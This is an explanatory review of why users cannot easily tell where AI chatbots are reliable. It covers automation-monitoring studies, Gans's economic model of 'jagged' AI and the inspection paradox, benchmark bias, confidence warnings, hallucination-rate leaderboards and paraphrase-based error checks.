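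The plant operators had to understand one pump, whose faults came in a few fixed forms. Each fault stayed the same throughout a version of the plant, so operators could learn how to deal with it. A chatbot user might ask for a translation, a tax rule and a piece of code within ten minutes, and each answer may fail for a different reason. How much operators learned about the pump is therefore a poor guide to how much users will learn about a chatbot. The trouble people had even with simpler systems is better evidence about chatbot users, because a wider range of tasks is unlikely to make learning easier.

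The operators and pilots also had the advantage of training that most chatbot users lack. In Lee's first study, operators practised for at least eight sessions and could start the experiment only after scoring over 80% in four runs in a row. Training didn't prevent every surprise for the pilots, but they managed the routine tasks well, and an untrained person might not have.

The gauge results depend most on the system's state being visible. A failed gauge had its pointer off centre, and the cockpit displayed the active mode even when pilots overlooked it. A chatbot's answer often looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Watching more closely should therefore help chatbot users less than it helped the participants monitoring gauges, except where failures are easy to see, as when code doesn't run.

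The pilots' automation also had known operating limits, so Sarter and Woods could check pilots' answers against correct ones, which an instructor could have taught. They therefore recommend training pilots on unusual situations in a simulator. Nobody has a complete list of the wordings that make a language model fail, so an instructor could teach only the patterns researchers have found, such as GPT-5.4's trouble with stacked negatives. An update or a change of settings could make even those patterns outdated.

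The effect of divided attention seems the most likely to carry over to AI use. People caught failures efficiently when they had nothing else to do but missed many when they were busy, and users often turn to AI because they are busy. The pilots' habit of staying with what they know may carry over too. Someone who uses a chatbot only for emails may know well how it handles them without realizing that they don't know how it handles contracts.

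Chatbot users tend to have more time to catch a failure than plant operators and pilots do. Participants in the gauge experiment had ten seconds, and a pilot aborting a takeoff has little more. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can usually take as long as they need, look things up or ask a colleague before acting. Users lose this advantage when an agent can issue a refund or delete a database on its own.

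## An economic model of users who cannot see where AI is reliable

Pilots and plant operators sometimes overlooked the instruments that showed what their automation was doing, but chatbot users have almost no such instruments. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, studies how this harms users. The paper presents a mathematical model of users who know how good an AI is on average but can't see how reliable it is on the task in front of them. Gans collected no data. The results follow from the model's assumptions, so their value depends on how well those assumptions describe real AI systems and users.

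### Tasks on a line

In the model, every task is a point on a line, and similar tasks are close together. Each task's correct answer is a number. The AI has the correct answers to some tasks and estimates the rest.

This picture comes from *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021), which used it to study which questions scientists should investigate. In their example, proteins with similar chemical sequences tend to have similar shapes, so finding one protein's shape helps researchers predict the shapes of others like it. Everyone in their model can see which answers are known, and therefore how precise each prediction is, whereas the user in Gans's model cannot see which answers are known.

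Correct answers vary along the line as a Brownian motion, a continuous but very jagged random path. The difference between the answers to two tasks averages zero, and its variance equals the distance between them. If the AI knows the answers at points a and b, its best estimate for a task x between them lies on the straight line joining those two answers. The variance of its error is:

(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)

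This is zero at a known point and highest in the middle of the gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length.

A user who relies on the AI for a task gets an expected payoff of:

1 − (error variance)/q

A perfect answer is worth 1, and doing without the AI is worth 0. The number q is the error variance at which the AI stops being worth using. It is higher when the stakes are lower or mistakes are easier to fix.

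### The rule for blind use

A user who cannot see where the AI is reliable has to decide whether to use it for every task or for none. The decision depends on the AI's average error variance over all tasks.

Within a gap of length X between neighbouring known points, the error variance averages X/6. The known points fall at random with a density of λ per unit of distance, so the nearest one on each side of a random task is an average of 1/λ away. The gap around the task therefore averages 2/λ, and the expected error variance is (2/λ)/6 = 1/(3λ). The gap around a random task is on average twice as long as the average gap between neighbouring points, 1/λ, because the task is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one.

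The blind user's average payoff is 1 − 1/(3λq), so blind use is worthwhile only if q is at least 1/(3λ). For example, with two known points per unit of distance (λ = 2), the threshold is 1/6.

Statisticians call the doubling of the average gap the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates it with a bridge whose pylons stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. An engineer who averages the gaps gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge travels 20% of the distance over short gaps and 80% over long ones, and so experiences an average gap of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

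Suppose q is 1, so the user can tolerate an average gap of up to 6 metres. The engineer's figure implies an error variance of 5/6 and a gain of 0.17 per task. The user's actual average error variance is 6.8/6, which gives a loss of 0.13 per task. A blind user should stay off this bridge, although the engineer's average suggests it is good enough.

### What it is worth to see the gaps

Suppose the user can see how reliable the AI is on each task. This user relies on it only where the error variance is below q. On the bridge, these places are the whole of each 2-metre gap and the parts of each 8-metre gap within 1.17 metres of a pylon. They make up 43% of the bridge, and using the AI only there earns an average of 0.24 per task across the whole bridge, compared with at most 0 for the blind user.

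Seeing the gaps also helps a user decide when to pay for extra reasoning, which Gans models as a second, independent estimate with its own error. Suppose this estimate has an error variance of 1 and costs 0.2. In the middle of an 8-metre gap, it cuts the error variance from 2 to 0.67 and, after that cost, turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 0.13. Near a pylon, where the variance might already be 0.2, it reduces the variance too little to cover its cost. A user who cannot see the gaps has to pay for reasoning on every task or on none.

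The value of this information depends on how good the AI already is. When known points fall at random, the model's formulas give these average payoffs per task:

| Density of known points | Blind user | User who sees local reliability | Share of tasks the second user gives the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the blind user's break-even level | 0 | 0.18 | 35% |
| Break-even level | 0 | 0.34 | 62% |
| Twice break-even | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
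| Four times break-even | 0.75 | 0.75 | 99% |

Gans treats scaling, which means building larger models with more data, as an increase in this density. Below the break-even level, scaling and information about where the AI works are complements. Doubling the density from half of break-even is worth nothing to blind users, who still don't use the AI, but it is worth 0.16 to users who can see where it works. Above break-even, scaling and information are substitutes. The next doubling is worth 0.50 to blind users but only about 0.2 to users with the information, because they were already avoiding the worst tasks. The information is worth most at break-even, where the AI is almost good enough to use blind.

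The table also limits Gans's claim that scaling makes an AI better on average without making it less jagged, which would help explain why surprising failures persist. Scaling may preserve relative unevenness, but it removes most of the resulting harm unless people respond by giving the AI tasks with higher stakes. If the number of pylons doubles and the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 metres, the user still spends 80% of the crossing over the longer gaps, but with q still at 1, no task on the bridge brings an expected loss. When points fall at random, going from the break-even density to four times that density cuts the share of loss-making tasks from 38% to about 1%.

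Improving the weakest areas can help users more than improving the AI everywhere. Adding a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre gap lowers the experienced average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while adding it in the middle of a 2-metre gap lowers that average only to 6.6 metres. The engineer's average falls to 3.3 metres in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have no reason to prefer the more useful pylon.

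### Learning the map

Most users can't see how reliable an AI is on a particular task, so they have to learn it by checking answers. Gans models a careful learner who believes that the AI is similarly reliable on similar tasks. The learner repeatedly tests whichever task they are least sure about, and each test gives a noisy measurement of the AI's error on that task.

After t tests, the learner's greatest remaining uncertainty about any task is at most roughly proportional to γ/t, where γ is the most that t tests could reveal about the whole map. γ grows faster with t when tasks differ in more ways, so each additional test may reduce the uncertainty less. For one common, moderately smooth kind of map, halving this limit takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks differ in one way and 16 times as many if they differ in nine.

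This theorem puts an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains, so it guarantees that a careful learner will do at least this well but leaves open whether they could do much better. Gans calls the result "a speed limit on mastery", which is inaccurate because a speed limit would show that users can't learn faster than a certain rate.

The conclusion that learning is slow may still be right, but a later assumption in the paper supports it better. Under that assumption, users who test one task learn nothing about tasks beyond a certain distance from it, so to learn about every task, they must test at least one within that distance of each. If covering the range of tasks takes ten tests when tasks differ in one respect, it takes at least 1,000 when they differ in three and at least a million when they differ in six. Bansal and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in their game,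 where scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew.

Real users would learn faster than the model predicts if failures followed broad rules, such as a weakness on stacked negatives, because one failure could then teach them about many distant tasks. They would learn more slowly if they didn't notice their AI's mistakes, since the model assumes that every test gives feedback that may be noisy but isn't misleading.

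There is little evidence on how much people learn in practice. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for its Claude models at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points for conversations on the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, type of use and country. This is consistent with slow learning, but Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. Experienced users may also have learned to write better requests without getting better at predicting failures.

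### The abstention trap

A user who has learned which tasks an AI fails at will avoid them, and so may not find out when the AI gets better at them. Gans calls this an "abstention trap". In Gans's model, cautious users rely on the AI only where they are confident that its error is small enough, and they get feedback only on the tasks they give it. If an update improves the AI on tasks far from any they have tested, their beliefs don't change and the improvement is worth nothing to them until they try something new, which they may never do.

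People more easily discover improvements close to what they already do. Suppose a user with q at 1 relies on the AI only near the pylons of an 8-metre gap, and an update adds a pylon in the middle, making the whole gap safe to use. One metre from an old pylon, the error variance falls from 0.875 to 0.75. The user may notice this small improvement and try tasks further out, where the gain is much larger.

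For this result, Gans assumes that an update never makes the AI worse at anything, so the only problem is a lack of information. But updates in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues could introduce new errors, and raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort made it much worse at one kind of logic question. Returning to a task after an update is therefore risky with real systems, though users can limit the harm by testing the AI on examples with known answers.

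The trap also requires that people learn only from their own use, but a colleague or a news report may tell them that a model has improved. Anthropic's data are weak evidence on whether experienced users retreat to a few safe tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of long-standing users' conversations and 22.2% of newer users', so experienced users' work was, if anything, slightly more varied. These are group averages, so many individuals could still be avoiding tasks that Claude can now do.

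### Do benchmarks make AI look too reliable?

Gans argues that benchmarks are subject to the engineer's mistake. If a benchmark contains one question per gap, its average error variance is 1/(6λ), half of what users experience. An organization that trusts the benchmark will adopt the AI whenever q is at least 1/(6λ), but workers who rely on the AI blindly will be worse off unless q is at least 1/(3λ).

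The factor of two comes from how the benchmark chooses its questions. A benchmark that drew tasks at random from the line, as users do, would land in long gaps as often as they do and would measure the same error. Real benchmark designers can't put one question in each gap, because they don't know where the gaps in an AI model's knowledge are. Many give equal weight to each subject or type of task, but a single subject may contain thousands of gaps, and questions drawn at random from it would still land in the long ones more often.

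Benchmarks can also make an AI look worse than it is for most users. Gans notes that BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, deliberately includes many rare ones. An average over those tasks could overstate how often users encounter errors. Chatbot Arena is closer to ordinary use because it ranks models on prompts that people submit themselves.

The model also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that Claude's use was uneven. They identified more than 3,000 work tasks in a sample of conversations from November 2025, but the ten most common made up 24% of the sample, and fixing software errors alone made up 6%. If developers improve their models most where people use them most, users will spend more of their time in short gaps. Someone who spent 80% of their time over the bridge's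 2-metre gaps would experience an average gap of 3.2 metres, less than the engineer's average of 5 metres.

Gans (2026) makes the claim conditional in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a version of the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. An organization's losses exceed what a benchmark predicts exactly when the tasks it uses AI for most are those the AI handles worst. This claim is much safer, but it leaves open how often that happens. Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, so an organization with many long tasks has some reason to worry. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports a comparison in which no benchmark for AI agents covered even half of all work activities. Such gaps make a benchmark's predictions less certain, but they don't show whether its scores are too high or too low.

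Gans recommends that AI providers publish results by type of task, so that organizations can weight the results by their own use. For example, suppose an assistant gets 98% of translations and 62% of legal citations right. It would be right 69% of the time for a law firm whose requests were four-fifths citations and one-fifth translations, and 91% of the time for an office with the opposite mix. This correction does not depend on the model's assumption that tasks lie along a line, or on the inspection paradox.

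### Nearby tasks and equivalent wordings

Gans introduces the model to explain why small changes in phrasing can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model explains why an AI can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks similar, but not why it can answer correctly under one wording and incorrectly under an equivalent one.

Reliability changes gradually along the line. The error variances of two tasks differ by no more than the distance between the tasks, so tasks 0.01 apart have error variances within 0.01 of each other. A user who could see how reliable the AI was on one task would know almost exactly how reliable it was on a neighbouring task.

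The size of the actual error is less predictable. Correct answers follow a jagged path while the AI's estimates follow straight lines, so the errors on those same two tasks would typically differ by about 0.1. If an answer counted as right only when it was close enough to the truth, the AI could pass one task and fail the next, because the tasks have different correct answers and its estimate is closer for one than for the other. That explanation doesn't apply to two equivalent wordings of a task, which have the same correct answer.

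If two wordings of a question were at the same point on Gans's line, the AI would give both the same answer, while wordings at different points would almost always have different correct answers and so would no longer be the same question. For the AI's answer to flip with the wording, it would have to treat the two wordings as far apart even though they share a correct answer, perhaps because only one resembles its training data. This is the situation Bansal and colleagues describe as representation mismatch, in which a user sees one input where the AI receives two. To include it, Gans's line would need a second layer, showing where each wording falls for the AI and where its meaning falls for the user.

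A user who understood the meaning perfectly would then still not know which gap the AI was in. Seeing the AI's local reliability would be even more valuable, but the user would have to see it for each wording, not just each question.

### Results that need fewer assumptions

Seeing where an AI is reliable benefits users whenever the AI helps on some tasks and hurts on others, as in the simpler example with payoffs of 4 and −16. The benefit doesn't depend on random gaps or jagged paths. For the same reason, a small improvement in an AI can be valuable to people who know where it works but worthless to people who are still right to avoid it.

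The size of the advantage is less certain, because the model's figures assume that users get perfect information about reliability at no cost. Gans notes that the advantage shrinks as this information becomes noisier, and disappears when the information is pure noise.

The model suggests that people can benefit from relying on an AI without knowing where it fails, because above the break-even level, blind use leaves them better off on average. Such use may still be unsafe. The basic payoff treats losses as proportional to error variance, so many good tasks can offset one very bad one. In an extension, Gans adds a term that grows with the square of the error variance to represent mistakes whose harm escalates.

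With the squared term, a blind user may prefer an AI that is slightly worse on average. The original bridge has a lower average error variance than one whose pylons are all 7 metres apart (1.13 against 1.17), so every blind user would prefer the original under the basic payoff. If the squared term has the same weight as the basic one, blind users with q below 3 do better on the evenly spaced bridge, because its worst tasks are less bad. For high-stakes work, these users therefore need to know how an AI's errors are distributed as well as how large they are on average, even if they can never tell which task they are on.

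## Warning users about individual answers

In Gans's model, users lose out because they can't see how reliable the AI is on the task in front of them. If a developer could attach a warning to every doubtful answer, users could check those answers and accept the rest without needing a mental model of where the AI fails. This is the main reply to the argument about unpredictable failures, and it challenges the premise that users can't tell which answers will be wrong. It succeeds only if the AI's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, users understand the warning, and they have a better option than accepting the answer.

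### The model's confidence and the user's

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might write next, so researchers can measure the probability it gave its chosen answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares this internal confidence with the confidence of people who saw only the answer and an explanation. The "calibration gap" is how much less closely people's confidence matches the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. The "discrimination gap" is how much worse people are than the model's internal confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

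GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked that model whether each of its answers was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 model answers with the usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

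Given one right answer and one wrong one, these people were more confident in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%. This is direct evidence that users can miss errors even with the answer in front of them. But most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and the trivia group was told not to look anything up. People who can search for the answer should do better. Knowing the subject might help too, although participants who rated their own knowledge highly were no better at judging the exam answers.

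Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately chose many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a broader sample, so even someone with an accurate idea of its usual performance would have overestimated it on the selected questions. The selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which did about as well on the selected questions as on the full set.

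### Putting the warning into words

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Some explanations were long (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words), and some had only the answer and the wording about sureness. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer, and also when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers who lengthen a chatbot's explanations may therefore lead users to trust answers more than they should.

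The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest warnings, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
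| People, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (0.5 is guessing)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Matched wording closed about 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o. It also reduced calibration error for all three models. People who read GPT-4o's matched explanations were better calibrated than GPT-4o itself.

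These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high internal confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than 0.589 but closing only about 37% of the gap. Participants also never used a system whose warnings consistently reflected its internal confidence. With practice, they might have learned to rely on the warnings more, or stopped noticing them.

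### Better trust without better decisions

Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help people answer the exam questions. After reading the model's answer, participants chose their own, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know what to replace it with.

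In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found the same problem with numerical warnings. They asked 72 participants to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, occupation and education. After 20 practice rounds, each participant made 40 predictions and could switch to an AI's prediction each time. Half the participants also saw the AI's confidence, shown as "correct N times out of 10" for similar people. Participants earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

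The scores improved trust calibration. People who saw them switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every level of confidence. The effect was similar when participants decided whether to use the AI before seeing its prediction. A confidence score can therefore help people decide whether to delegate a task if the system can produce it beforehand, unlike the ratings that agents gave after finishing their work.

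But the scores did not make people's final predictions reliably more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants on their own were right 65% of the time. When the AI was unsure, the case was usually hard for people too, and on average they did worse than the AI at every level of its confidence. Unless participants could tell when their own judgment was better than the AI's, their best strategy was to follow the AI every time, whatever its score.

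Zhang and colleagues had hoped that people with extra information would do better. They gave some participants an AI that lacked data on whether each person was married, and pointed out that the participants had this information. This made no significant difference. The extra fact may have been too small an advantage, since the AI was only one percentage point less accurate without it on ordinary cases.

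A confidence score is much more useful to someone who has a good alternative to accepting the AI's answer, such as the "compute" button in the game by Bansal and colleagues. With that game's payoffs (4 cents for accepting a right answer, −16 for accepting a wrong one, 0 for pressing the button), accepting an answer is better than pressing the button only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. Suppose an AI gives equal numbers of answers with 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence, and the answers at each level are right exactly that often. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so a user who accepts everything loses an average of 1 cent per question. A user who accepts only the 85% and 95% answers, and presses the button for the rest, gains an average of 0.8 cents.

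Explanations of individual predictions did not have the same effect as the scores. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, nine people saw a chart of how much each detail had contributed to the AI's prediction. They relied on the AI about equally whether its confidence was high or low, as did people who received no extra information. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

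### When the AI is confidently wrong

Even perfectly calibrated warnings miss some errors. In the example with five levels of confidence, one in ten answers the user accepts is still wrong. The warnings cover 84% of the AI's errors but flag 60% of its answers. The user gains 0.8 cents per question, compared with 3 cents for someone who knew which answers were wrong.

When a wrong answer costs more, the user needs more confidence before accepting one. If a wrong answer costs 100 cents, accepting even an answer with 95% confidence loses 1.2 cents on average. No answer is then safe enough to accept, so the user should do every task by hand and the warnings don't help.

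Warnings may also make people less careful with answers that don't have one. A user who used to catch 90% of the errors by checking every answer would miss more by trusting all the unflagged ones, while a user who used to catch only half would miss fewer. The experiments with gauges, in which people grew complacent about consistently reliable automation, suggest this risk is real, but they didn't test warnings.

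Real models are also imperfectly calibrated. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite a study in which leading models made things up in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks and still expressed high confidence. They note that models do this more often with rare diseases, which appear less in the training data. Patients and many doctors also know least about these diseases, so they would have trouble catching an error without a warning.

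Hu and colleagues report that rewarding models during training for expressing uncertainty reduces confident errors but does not eliminate them. A model trained this way may also respond "I don't know" to questions it could have answered correctly.

To help with failures caused by wording, a warning would have to appear when the user's wording produces a wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues used only one wording per question, so their experiments can't show whether a model's confidence drops when rewording a question changes its answer from right to wrong. If the model is equally confident in both answers, its warnings won't help users tell which one is wrong.

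### Guessing or declining to answer

A model can also warn its user by declining to answer. Ordinary benchmarks discourage this, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know" and a guess might be right. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, created the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which launched with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, to penalize wrong guesses. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

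Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the company's October results. Astra still answered more questions correctly than Argon, and only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

The payoffs from the assembly-line game show how much this difference could matter. Suppose a user accepts every answer a model gives and answers by hand the questions it declines. If the model's hallucination rate is 59%, it has to answer at least 70% of all the questions correctly for the user to break even. If the rate is 4%, it has to answer only 14% correctly. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark in September, at 67%. The benchmark's questions are difficult, so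 these figures are a poor guide to how often the models get everyday questions wrong.

A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the September leaderboard, at 1%. But a model can guess less often without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and was at least as accurate.

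GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% may not be comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 51%, so it isn't necessarily a step back. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed some questions from the benchmark, added new ones and corrected others.

Rewording a question can also change whether a model declines to answer, as it did with Qwen-3 1.7B, so a user might get "I don't know" with one wording and a confident wrong answer with another.

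### Asking the same question several ways

If the answer depends on the wording, a user could try several wordings. Faghih and colleagues tested an automatic version of this method on part of SimpleQA, the benchmark of obscure facts. In "self-paraphrasing", the model writes several paraphrases of the question and then gives one final answer with all of them in its context. Six of the seven models gave more right answers this way, but most of them also gave many more wrong ones.

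| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original question | 9.2% | 39.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5, self-paraphrasing | 12.3% | 68.2% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1, original question | 39.4% | 50.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4.1, self-paraphrasing | 41.8% | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o, original question | 20.9% | 25.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o, self-paraphrasing | 18.4% | 18.9% | 62.7% |

GPT-3.5 gave about nine additional wrong answers for each additional right one, because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4o declined more questions and gave fewer right answers, but a larger share of its attempts were right. The researchers describe self-paraphrasing as a way to recover knowledge the model already has, which fits GPT-4.1's small gain better than GPT-3.5's results.

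Self-paraphrasing also hides whether different wordings would have led to different answers, because the model produces only one. Asking the model each version of the question separately would reveal any contradictions.

Choosing the most common answer across different wordings of a prompt would not be enough to prevent errors. On the four benchmarks used by Faghih and colleagues, doing so raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 0.1 points on SimpleQA and lowered it on the other three. Disagreement between the answers may be more useful as a warning to check them than as a way to find the right one.

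The published totals for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA give a rough idea of how well such a warning could work. For every 1,000 questions, they imply the following:

| Results across all wordings | Original answer right | Original answer not right |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every wording | 585 | 0 |
| Right in some wordings only | 178 | 94 |
| Right in no wording | 0 | 143 |

Suppose a user asks every version of each question and treats any contradiction between the answers as a warning. All 272 questions in the middle row would trigger a warning. This would catch 94 of the 237 failures (40%) but raise false alarms on 178 of the 763 right answers (23%). Without a warning, the original answer would be right 80% of the time, compared with 76% across all questions.

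This is a modest improvement, though the check could do better than these figures suggest. The answers to some of the 143 questions GPT-4.1 never got right may contradict each other, which would also alert the user. GPT-4.1 also declined some of the questions counted as failures, so the user already had a warning. But another table by Faghih and colleagues gives a lower rate of disagreement for the same model and benchmark, so the estimate is approximate. The estimate also assumes users can tell a real contradiction from a difference in phrasing. A proper test would show people the conflicting answers and measure how many errors they then avoid.

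Researchers also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and grouping the answers that mean the same thing, as Hu and colleagues describe. This method detects answers that vary at random. It can miss a failure caused by wording, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time to one version of a question and the right answer to another. Rewording the question can expose that failure, but neither method catches an error that the model repeats under every wording. Such errors may be common on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions.

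### A profile of strengths and weaknesses

Users could also learn a model's weaknesses before asking it anything. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose publishing a "jaggedness profile" for each model, showing how it compares with people on a range of abilities. These could be mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, or practical skills such as writing and coding.

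For each ability, the profile gives the difference between the model's score and the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. In the researchers' example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on a mathematics contest where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its value is (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99. It scored 41% on a test of visual puzzles where people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a value of −1.02. The researchers suggest capping values at a limit such as ±3 so that one superhuman ability doesn't dominate the profile.

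They also propose a single "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of these values. On the two tests, it fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for the newer Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the newer model did much better on the puzzles. Two tests are far too few to describe a model's abilities, and the researchers offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

Morris and colleagues suggest that profiles could help people choose a model and decide how much to trust it on a given task. A model could also use its profile to add a caveat, or recommend another model, when a request falls in one of its weak areas. The researchers acknowledge that this information might confuse people, and they did not test it on users.

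A profile would help warn users that an assistant is, for example, much better at translation than at legal citations. But a comparison with people doesn't tell users how likely an answer is to be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far above the human average in the mathematics contest but still got about one problem in eight wrong. The index is even less informative about errors, because it is zero for any model that is ahead of or behind people by the same amount on every ability, however often the model fails.

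A profile that scores a model by ability can't show which wording of a question will fail, because different wordings test the same ability and get the same score. However, a failure that follows a recognizable pattern, such as GPT-5.4's trouble with stacked negatives, could have its own entry. Morris and colleagues discuss prompting mainly as a reason users' experience of a model may differ from its benchmark results.

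Developers could extend the profile to show how often rewording changes a model's results on each kind of task. A GPT-4.1 user would then know that trying several wordings is more worthwhile for obscure facts than for school arithmetic, but would still have to find out which answer was right.
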